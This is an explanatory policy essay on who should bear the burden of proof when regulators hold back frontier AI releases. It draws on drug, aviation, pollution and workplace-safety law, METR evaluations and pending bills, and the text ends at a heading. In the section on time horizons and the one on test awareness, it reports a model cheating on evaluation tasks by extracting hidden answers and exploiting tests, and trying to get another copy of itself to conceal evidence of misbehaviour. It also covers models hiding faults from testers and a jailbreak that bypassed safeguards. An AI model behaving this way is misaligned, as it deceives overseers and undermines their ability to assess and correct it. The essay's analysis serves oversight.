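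Withdrawing an approval can take a long time. In October 2000 the FDA proposed to withdraw its approval of Baytril, an antibiotic that farmers gave to poultry, because its use encouraged resistant bacteria that could infect people. The manufacturer, Bayer, had the burden of persuasion and lost, but the withdrawal did not take effect until September 2005. In an emergency the health secretary can suspend an approval immediately, a power first used in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug. Usually the company withdraws a dangerous medicine itself, to protect its reputation and avoid lawsuits.

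Aviation law shifts the burden of proof to the regulator once a certificate has been issued. If the FAA revokes a certificate and the holder appeals to the National Transportation Safety Board, the FAA has to prove its case. The holder normally keeps the certificate during the appeal, unless the FAA declares an emergency. These rules protect manufacturers and airlines that have invested heavily in an approved design.

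The rule for medicines seems better suited to frontier models when a regulator learns of a new danger after release. The developer can still provide evidence about its own model more easily than anyone else, and people may discover the most important facts only after millions of users have tried it. But as the five-year dispute over Baytril shows, a company that has the burden of persuasion can still benefit from delay if its product stays on sale during the dispute.

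### How often medicine regulators get it wrong

A regulator can approve a product that turns out to be dangerous, or keep a good one from people who need it. Downing and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, looked for the first kind of error in 222 medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Over a median of almost 12 years, 71 of them (32 per cent) had a new safety problem serious enough for a prominent warning, a public safety notice or withdrawal. Companies withdrew only three. The FDA therefore often approved medicines without knowing about an important risk, but few of them turned out to have no acceptable use.

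The second kind of error is harder to count. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks et al., 2014) examined 302 applications for new drugs. The FDA initially turned down 151 of them and later approved 71 of those, after a median delay of 435 days. Some of these delays kept useful drugs from patients for no good reason, while others gave companies time to find the right dose or correct a poor study. The figures don't separate the two, and they leave out drugs that companies never developed because approval was too expensive.

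*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) examines a 1992 reform that let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to review drugs faster. It estimates that earlier access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. This is good evidence that the FDA had been too slow, but not that companies should sell drugs without approval, because the agency still reviewed every drug.

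These studies also describe products whose harms doctors can usually detect and count in individual patients. They provide little evidence about a model that might do no serious harm for two years and then contribute to a catastrophe.

### Approval for frontier models

*Certified Safe* adapts the FAA's process for a new agency called the Federal AI Administration. Before training a model, a developer would predict how capable it will be at several points during training and get permission to begin. If the model exceeded the predictions, the agency could require stronger security or pause the training. A developer that overestimated its model's capabilities would pay for security it didn't need, so it would have a reason to predict accurately.

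During training, the developer and the agency would agree on a certification basis and a plan of experiments. The developer would run the experiments afterwards, and the agency would repeat some of them, ideally without announcing which. The agency would also have full access to the model and could run its own private tests. Its certificate would cover only a particular kind of release, so a developer whose model wasn't safe enough for the public could still apply to offer it to vetted customers.

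#### Tests and products that keep changing

Carpenter and Ezell object that drug approval depends on conditions that frontier AI doesn't yet meet. A drug is an identifiable molecule, and its likely harms are mostly known. Researchers know what liver damage looks like, which tests reveal it, and how to estimate its frequency from a large trial. Nobody can use the same method to estimate how often a model will contribute to a biological attack, because there is no large sample of such attacks.

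*Certified Safe* acknowledges that the FAA can require a commercial space launch company to keep the expected number of casualties from certain hazards below 0.0001, but no reliable method exists for producing such a number for most large-scale risks from AI. The paper also describes writing a list of requirements that would together establish that a model is ready for release as a "deep challenge". A developer could meet every requirement on the list and still miss a serious danger.

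A model can also change after release. Customers can retrain it on their own data or connect it to tools that make it more capable, and the developer may change its safeguards every week. *Certified Safe* would require repeating a large sample of the earlier tests after further training. That is reasonable for a major update, but a similar rule for every patch would leave known flaws unfixed while the developer waited for approval. Drug law lets a company strengthen a warning on a label before the FDA has approved the new wording. An AI regulator could similarly let developers tighten safeguards immediately and require approval only for changes that make a model more capable or more widely available.

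If no developer can prove that its model is safe, a law requiring such proof effectively bans release. Officials would probably avoid this by approving models that pass whatever tests exist, and the public might take approval as stronger evidence of safety than it is.

#### Safety cases

A safety case partly addresses this problem, because a developer can use one when there is no standard test. A common notation, which engineers have used for railways and submarines, lays out the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it, and the evidence for each smaller claim at the bottom. The claim that a novice can't use a model to make a weapon might depend on claims about what the model knows, how often its classifiers fail, and how quickly staff notice suspicious accounts.

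Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests requiring a safety case before a large training run. The regulator would later decide whether to authorise release based on independent tests. If the tests didn't show the model to be acceptably safe, the regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. This is less severe than refusing release outright, but the regulator could keep asking for more indefinitely if nobody had decided how much evidence was enough.

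The main advantage of a structured argument is that it is easier to challenge than a list of test results. It doesn't create evidence, however, and a long argument can be weaker than it looks. If a case needs eight independent claims to be true and each is 95 per cent certain, the whole case is only about 66 per cent certain (0.95⁸). Safeguards that back each other up reduce the risk of failure. If either of two would stop an attack and each independently fails 5 per cent of the time, both fail only 0.25 per cent of the time. That figure depends on the safeguards being independent, which is hard to show when the same jailbreak might defeat both.

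#### Third Way and Amodei

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls for mandatory vetting of every new frontier model before release. Evaluators would assess whether the model is safe to release, and a model that fails would stay off the market. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure could use a model before the public, and decisions to block or release it would be temporary and reversible as far as possible.

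Sexton accepts that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact". But he doesn't say what should happen to a model that neither clearly passes nor clearly fails, like the one in the disputed release. His vetting body would need a rule for such cases more urgently than a bigger budget.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposes regulation modelled on agencies like the FAA. A qualified third party would test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three risks. The government could block a model whose risks were unacceptable, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

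His essay describes two burdens of proof. In the comparison with aviation, he would block or reverse a release if the model did "not meet high standards of safety", which presumably means the developer must show that its model meets them. In his list of proposals, the government may block a model only if "it is determined" to present unacceptable risks, which seems to put the burden on the government. The disputed release would wait under the first version but probably go ahead under the second. Anthropic's draft bill, which would require the government to go to a judge, follows the second.

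The comparison with cars also helps Amodei and Sexton less than it seems to. Sexton lists cars among the products that the United States vets before sale, but American carmakers certify their own cars. The government writes the standards and can order a recall only after establishing a defect or a violation. Car regulation is therefore closer to a suspension regime.

#### What a developer can prove

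The objection about missing tests defeats any law that requires a developer to prove its model is safe in general. It is much weaker against a law that requires proof of something narrower, for instance that experienced testers spent 500 hours attacking the safeguards and that the developer fixed every bypass they found. A developer can prove that, and a regulator can check it. The drug-law phrase "all methods reasonably applicable" also lets the required tests improve as the science does.

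Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. The FDA's powers and the science of drug trials developed together over decades, and testers have learned a good deal about frontier models since 2024. But Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak in Fable 5 despite its long testing. That counts against treating a certificate as proof of safety, though a search by good testers that finds nothing is still worth more than no search. Carpenter and Ezell also recognise that learning from experience is risky because society may not recover from the worst mistakes.

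### Dividing the burden

Legislators could split the burden of proof by requiring the developer to produce the evidence and the regulator to justify overriding the release. The developer can supply evidence easily because it has the model, the test records and the money for more tests. It is fair to ask the regulator to justify an order that stops someone from selling a product. In the disputed release, the developer would have to hand over its logs, describe every variation its staff had tried and give outside testers access. The regulator would then have to show that the risk was too high.

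This arrangement fails if the developer produces too little evidence for the regulator to make its case. The law can address this by counting missing evidence against the developer, much as courts may assume that a relevant document destroyed by a party was unfavorable to that party. The rule should apply only to evidence the developer could reasonably have supplied. Otherwise, every unanswered scientific question would become a reason to refuse release, and the developer would again have to prove things that cannot be proved.

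Here the developer chose the launch date and could have supplied the evidence by waiting only a few weeks for the test, so it is fair to count the missing result against the developer. That would not be fair if the developer had offered access a month earlier and the evaluator had lacked the staff to use it.

The rules could also require less proof for a short hold than for a long one. The US government does this with its contractors. It can suspend a company from new contracts on "adequate evidence" of misconduct, roughly enough to support a reasonable belief that it occurred, and the suspension normally ends after a year unless legal proceedings have begun. To bar the company for longer, generally up to three years, officials must show that the misconduct more likely than not occurred. In aviation, the FAA grounded the 737 MAX 9 a day after the door-panel accident, before investigators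 had established the cause.

A three-week hold on the disputed release would fit this pattern. The regulator would need a reasonable suspicion that the patch is incomplete, which the recent bypass and untested fix probably justify. After three weeks, the release would go ahead unless the tests had found a problem or the developer had obstructed them.

Regulators sometimes allow a product to be sold in return for a promise of evidence later. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. A developer has a stronger reason to finish a test if the release depends on it.

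### Where the FRONTIER Act puts the burden

According to Rep. Trahan's office's summary of the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have to publish their safety frameworks and pay for annual audits. The very largest would also have to give a licensed verifier access to unredacted records at any time. Daily fines would back these burdens of production. But the Commerce Secretary would have the burden of persuasion when seeking to stop a model.

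Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer that challenges a provisional order gets a hearing, where the Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. Section 8 doesn't define that term. If judges gave it the meaning it has for contractors, the Secretary would need only a reasonable belief that the risk existed. That standard would suit a 45-day hold. But the Secretary also runs the hearing or appoints the officer who does, so the department would be judging its own evidence.

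The burden of proof changes as the dispute goes on. Each renewal of a final order needs a new finding, so an order can't continue merely because the developer has failed to prove its model safe. In court, though, the developer would have to show that the final order was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. It generally couldn't sue over a provisional order until a final one followed. A developer that wants an order lifted early must apply to the Secretary, and the bill doesn't specify who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

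Section 8 also has no rule that missing evidence counts against the developer. In the disputed release, if the developer were among the very largest, the department could order an extra assessment of a significant change in risk, and the patch might well count as one. But the developer could release the model on the fifth day, while the verifier was still testing, unless the Secretary found an emergency.

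## Risks that testing cannot confirm or rule out

Another three weeks of testing would probably show whether the patch in the disputed release works. But more testing would not settle every open question about a model, so before ordering a delay, a regulator needs to know whether it could resolve the uncertainty she faces.

Some risks are unverified only because nobody has tested them yet. Examples are the patch and a model's behaviour with a tool that customers will connect to it next month. Researchers could test other risks only at great expense or danger. The most direct way to find out whether a novice could make a deadly virus with a model's help is to let novices try, which no responsible laboratory would do. Present methods cannot test still other risks. For example, nobody knows how to measure the chance that a model that behaves well in every test will behave differently afterwards.

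A delay helps most when a risk can be tested but nobody has tested it yet, because the regulator will know more when the delay ends. If present methods can't measure the risk, the regulator will know about as much after three weeks as before, so "we need more time" is a poor reason for a hold, and the regulator has to decide on the existing evidence. Risks that can't be measured now can become measurable later, however, because methods improve and researchers can sometimes replace a dangerous experiment with a safe one that resembles it.

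### Why finding nothing proves little

Testers can confirm that a model is able to produce dangerous instructions by getting it to do so, but if they fail, they haven't ruled out the risk, because other methods might work.

When testers search for a flaw and find none, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely they were to find a flaw if one existed. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model's safeguards can be bypassed. If the testers had a 90 per cent chance of finding an existing bypass, their failure to find one should lower her estimate to about 9 per cent (0.05 ÷ 0.55). If they had only a 30 per cent chance, her estimate should fall only to about 41 per cent (0.35 ÷ 0.85). She can roughly estimate the testers' success rate by planting known flaws in a copy of the safeguards and counting how many they find, although planted flaws may be easier to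 find than real ones.

Testing a classifier on many attempts provides less assurance than it seems to. If the classifier stops all of 1,000 attempts, its miss rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, no more than about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, it could still miss about 3,000 of a million attempts. The calculation also assumes that the test attempts resemble real ones, but real attackers repeat and share whatever works.

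Tests of safeguards also go out of date. A result applies to one version of the model and its classifiers, under the attacks that testers knew about at the time. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that attackers may find new methods even if the model stays the same, so developers have to keep checking that their safeguards work. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but officials learned of Amazon's bypass three days after the release. A regulator could reasonably put an expiry date on any finding that a safeguard held.

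### Estimates on both sides of a threshold

Even a careful measurement may not show whether a model has crossed a threshold. In June, METR (2026) used a set of software tasks to try to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

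Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
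|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. If a law required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 40 hours, about a working week, Sol would be exempt under the standard method and covered under the other two. Different methods can be reasonable. A model that steals the answer hasn't done the task, but it has shown some skill at breaking into systems, which matters to a regulator worried about cyberattacks. Legislators who want a numerical threshold should also specify the scoring rule, before anyone knows whom each rule would favour.

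METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research. It relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI likewise rated the model below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The two judgements are not fully independent. METR also warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight, because OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

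METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, models did worse at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. This is mildly reassuring for now, but people have to score such tasks by hand, so a regulator will get the results more slowly than those of coding tests.

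#### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of progress, and a second METR study produced an estimate very close to it. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) that in August the company did not believe its models had reached the threshold, and that it invited METR to check.

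METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and compared how fast the company's benchmark scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's overall range was wider, from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A regulator who looked only at released models would have missed part of the acceleration.

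METR's best estimate is that progress has not quite doubled, but at the upper end of its range progress has tripled. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A law that uses such a threshold would have to specify whether the best estimate must cross it or whether a realistic chance of having crossed it is enough.

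Giving regulators more access would help only partly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A regulator with legal powers could demand to see that evidence. But METR's researchers had seen it, and both they and Anthropic's researchers were still very unsure how to interpret much of it.

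### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology comes from an experiment that left out the most dangerous part. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading AI models without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

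Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps, even when they didn't finish.

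The trial's finding of "no significant difference" does not allow an official to conclude that the models were harmless. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, raising that chance to 80 per cent would require roughly 630 people.

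The result still limits how alarmed a regulator should be about those models. If AI multiplied the success rate by 2.6, about one novice in six would have completed the core tasks, up from one in fifteen. The volunteers also had a fully equipped laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to find the materials and set up a laboratory. But Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case, since models have improved and people are getting better at using them. The trial ran from June to August 2025, and the developers had released newer models by the time it was published in February 2026.

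### Models that recognise a test

If a model can tell that it is in a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. METR saw Sol reason a good deal about its test environment. If a later model mentioned tests less often, counting those mentions would not show whether it noticed tests less often or noticed them without saying so.

A clean test result is hard to interpret, because a well-behaved model and a model that hides its faults well would both produce one. METR was reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because that suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It would be more worried by a future model with far fewer visible faults, which might have learned to avoid detection. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

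METR thinks ordinary tests before release cannot settle whether a model is misaligned, because the evidence is in the developer's internal systems, such as its records of how staff use the model and what its monitors catch. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes periodic assessments of a whole company as a much more promising way to assess misalignment than assessments of one model at its public release. This is a reason for regulators to inspect developers on a regular schedule. A regulator that starts asking only when a model is due for release will probably learn very little about misalignment during a short hold.

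### How developers support their ratings

A developer's risk rating can be right even if its evidence is poor. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concerns Anthropic's February 2026 report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from these models automating research as very low. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of its autonomy tests that they were no longer informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

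The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50 per cent, so a respondent who thought the chance was 1 per cent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45 per cent. Five people initially gave another answer, and Anthropic contacted them individually to clarify. One of them never directly answered the question.

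METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. METR's own tests helped persuade it, as did months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports that the model was automating any dangerous field. A regulator can't have evidence from public use before a release. METR also objected that AI might greatly speed up research long before it could do all the research itself. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had already begun to speed up when the company published its report.

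Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The scores are partly subjective, and a company may be more careful than its framework suggests. But unless a developer states how much risk it accepts, a regulator can't tell whether a missing test would have changed the developer's decision.

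### Lead in petrol

American courts dealt with a similar problem in the 1970s, when regulators wanted to restrict chemicals that were probably harmful at everyday levels but whose harm they couldn't measure precisely. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. The Clean Air Act allowed it to restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Doctors knew lead was poisonous in large doses, but people also took it in from food, water and old paint, so researchers couldn't isolate the harm from exhaust fumes. Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, sued the agency.

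In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld the order by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that a danger is a risk of harm, so the EPA didn't have to wait until it could prove that exhaust fumes had injured people. The court also said that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a lower probability could be enough if the harm would be worse. The EPA could draw conclusions from trends, imperfect data and suspected links between facts, provided it explained them rationally and didn't rely on guesses.

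Some of the best evidence came after the EPA had acted. Between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead in gasoline, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by about 37 per cent.

### Benzene in the workplace

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) was less successful with benzene, which causes leukaemia. In 1978 it cut the permitted level in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Most of the evidence of harm came from workers exposed to much higher levels. OSHA argued that nobody had found a safe level for a substance that causes cancer, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage.

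The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980 in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, known as the Benzene case. No opinion had a majority. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, said that OSHA first had to show that the old limit more likely than not left workers with a significant risk. For example, he said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour to be significant.

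Stevens did not require scientific certainty and allowed OSHA to use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, objected that workers would bear the consequences of what doctors didn't know. After estimating the risk, OSHA issued the same limit again in 1987, by which time workers had waited nine years for it. OSHA estimated that exposure at the old limit over a working lifetime would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. On that estimate, the first limit had been justified.

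### Applying the two cases to AI

The courts were interpreting different laws, and neither case would bind a judge interpreting a new AI statute. But legislators could choose either approach.

Suppose officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that a patch fails. If it fails, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone uses the model in an attack that kills 10,000 people. If it works, the risk is negligible. Under the Benzene approach the officials would lose, because it is more likely than not that the risk is insignificant. Under the Ethyl approach they could weigh the 30 per cent chance against the size of the attack, and they might win if they could explain where the 30 per cent came from.

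Under the Benzene approach, an AI regulator would have to decide in advance how much risk is significant, then collect evidence of the kind that Hong and colleagues produced, preferably from larger trials. That would be healthy discipline, and developers would know what to argue about. But she could act on a risk that present methods can't measure only if she could fill the gap with assumptions that reputable scientists support. Such support may be hard to find. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Acting on such a risk would be harder still under a clear-mistake rule, since competent assessors would almost always disagree about it.

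Under the Ethyl approach, the regulator would have to explain in writing why she concluded from the evidence that the model is dangerous, and address the evidence against that conclusion. She could act before a catastrophe, but she might also abuse this freedom. Almost any probability will justify an order if the imagined harm is large enough, and a developer can't disprove a risk that nobody can test. Lead was an easier case in one respect, because doctors had seen what large doses did to people. Nobody has seen a frontier model cause a catastrophe, so the argument for an order depends more on theory than it did for lead.

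The EU's "serious and substantiated concern" is closer to Ethyl. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders also resemble Ethyl, but its final orders, which need a full finding, are closer to Benzene. This combination seems sensible for a risk that nobody has tested yet, because officials can use the provisional order to run the test. But it works badly when testing is impossible, since the Secretary would have no better evidence when the provisional order expired.

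### The missing facts in the disputed release

Several teams could spend a week attacking the patch with rewordings, translations and other ways to get the same information. The regulator could plant a few flaws to test how well the teams find them. A week is long enough to expose an obvious failure, but finding no failures after three weeks would be stronger evidence that the patch works. The testing would delay the launch by at least a couple of days.

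Testing whether the model's answers would help a novice in a laboratory would take about a year. Hong and colleagues needed almost eight months from their first session to publication, and a trial large enough to detect a moderate effect would need about four times as many people. The developer would probably have replaced the model by the time the results came out, so holding one release for such a trial makes little sense. The government could instead run regular trials with harmless substitutes and apply the latest result to similar models.

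No test can show that no way around the safeguards remains, or how many people are able and willing to make a biological weapon and would choose this model to help them. If the patch fails in the first week, the regulator has evidence about this model and may meet even the Benzene standard. If the patch holds, the remaining doubts apply about equally to every comparable model already on sale, so they are a poor reason to block only this one.

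## Whether an auditor, an agency or a court decides

If a week of attacks breaks the patch in the disputed release, the decision whether to launch could fall to the evaluator who found the first bypass, a government agency or a judge. The proposals of 2026 divide that decision among the three in quite different ways.

### Four powers an evaluator could have

An evaluator's weakest power is the right to publish its disagreement with the developer. METR has this right when it reviews Anthropic's reports, although Anthropic may redact non-public information. A published objection can embarrass a company into delaying a release, but the company can still go ahead.

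An evaluator may also have the power or duty to notify a regulator. This adds little unless the regulator has staff to read the warning and legal authority to act on it. An evaluator with the power to trigger a hold can stop the release for a fixed period while someone else decides whether it goes ahead, whereas a veto lets the evaluator make that decision itself.

A private organisation's veto over a model's release would be hard to defend in an American court. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which a majority of coal producers and miners could set working hours for the rest of the industry. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it let a private company help run a telephone subsidy because the Federal Communications Commission kept the final say. If an agency could lift a private organisation's hold on a release, the arrangement would be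 much closer to the second case.

In the disputed release, an evaluator who could only publish would write that nobody outside the company had tested the patch, and the model would go on sale. If the evaluator could notify an agency, the agency would have at most five days to react. An evaluator who could trigger a hold would get the patch tested before the model went on sale.

### What evaluators can do under current laws and proposals

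No evaluator appears to have a hold or a veto under any of the main arrangements of 2026.

Of the three state laws on frontier models, only Illinois's SB 315 requires third-party audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Auditors' findings may embarrass a developer or help a prosecutor, but DLA Piper mentions no power to stop a release. Federal legislation could also override the audit requirement. Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 315 among the state laws that the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause targets. Anthropic's draft bill, the AEGIS Act, would also override state rules on third-party audits, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

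The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of outside reviewer. An annual auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own safety framework, however weak that framework was. A licensed verification organisation would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a verifier.

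Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the verifier reports to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether those plans are adequate. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary alone decides whether to issue an order.

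Anthropic's draft sets the same 72-hour deadline, but a federal judge in Washington, D.C., would decide, and no agency could suspend a model on its own, as CNA reports. In the disputed release, an evaluator who used all 72 hours would leave officials two days to find and persuade a judge.

Companies made weaker promises in September. Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI. Evaluators who work inside a company may notice problems that an outsider with two weeks of access would miss. But the pledges are voluntary, so an evaluator who objected to a launch would have no legal means of stopping it. The White House accord, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding",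 NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court.

### Pay, access and independence

Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act has the same rule for annual auditors. This prevents a developer from paying for a particular result, but the developer can still hire someone more lenient next time, and an evaluator with only a handful of possible customers will know that.

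An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the way auditors are chosen and paid greatly affects how truthfully they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of these factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. Repeat checks would probably work less well for AI, because the risk from a model is harder to measure than pollution, but random assignment and central payment should still help.

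The FRONTIER Act relies more on licensing. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems despite their wish to please the developers who hire them. They would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless an injured person could prove wilful misconduct. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this kind of verification, says competing verifiers could improve their methods faster than Congress could rewrite a law. But competition could also lower standards if developers pick the most lenient verifier, so the system depends heavily on how willing officials are to revoke licences.

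Access is a separate problem. Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act could question staff and inspect systems as well as records, and they must report any serious limits on their access. But they may not be free to publish the evidence they see, as METR found when Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. A government agency is less likely to depend on the developer's goodwill. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry. Government assessments would be more independent of the developers, but not of the president.

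### Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) sets out several ways to give a government power over releases. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Their models would be tested for the same four risks as in Amodei's essay, including biological weapons and automated research.

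Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to hire an evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and the most capable models, and would say in a published review whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish its concerns. To stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. It also suggests pooled funding and a waiting period before evaluators can take jobs with developers.

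An agency would then review the published reports for four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer or the evaluator found that the models pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

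For any of these violations, the agency could seek a fine or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects it. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use.

The framework offers three limits on this power, which legislators could combine. First, the agency might have to sue for a remedy instead of imposing it. If a catastrophe were imminent, it could be allowed to act at once, but its order would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Second, the agency would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers would have a fast appeal. Third, under what Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", the agency could act only on the four violations and not "based on its own assessment of risk".

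Cabined discretion would make it much harder for an official to invent a danger to punish a company, because somebody outside the agency would have to find the danger first. But it would also leave the agency unable to act on its own knowledge if, for example, government biologists thought a model was dangerous while the developer and a qualified evaluator with ample access both rated it safe. Developers would have a reason to leave cautious conclusions about danger out of their reports, since admitting significant risk would be grounds for a ban. Anthropic would prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements, but that would not usually cover an optimistic estimate.

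The third violation fits the disputed release well. The evaluator had two weeks and no chance to test the patch, so the agency could argue that the evaluation was inadequate and would not have to show that the model was dangerous. The developer could reply that no evaluation was due, because evaluators would review its risk reports rather than each model before launch. It must publish those reports at least every six months. Anyone who adopts the framework would need to close this gap.

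#### From the framework to the bill

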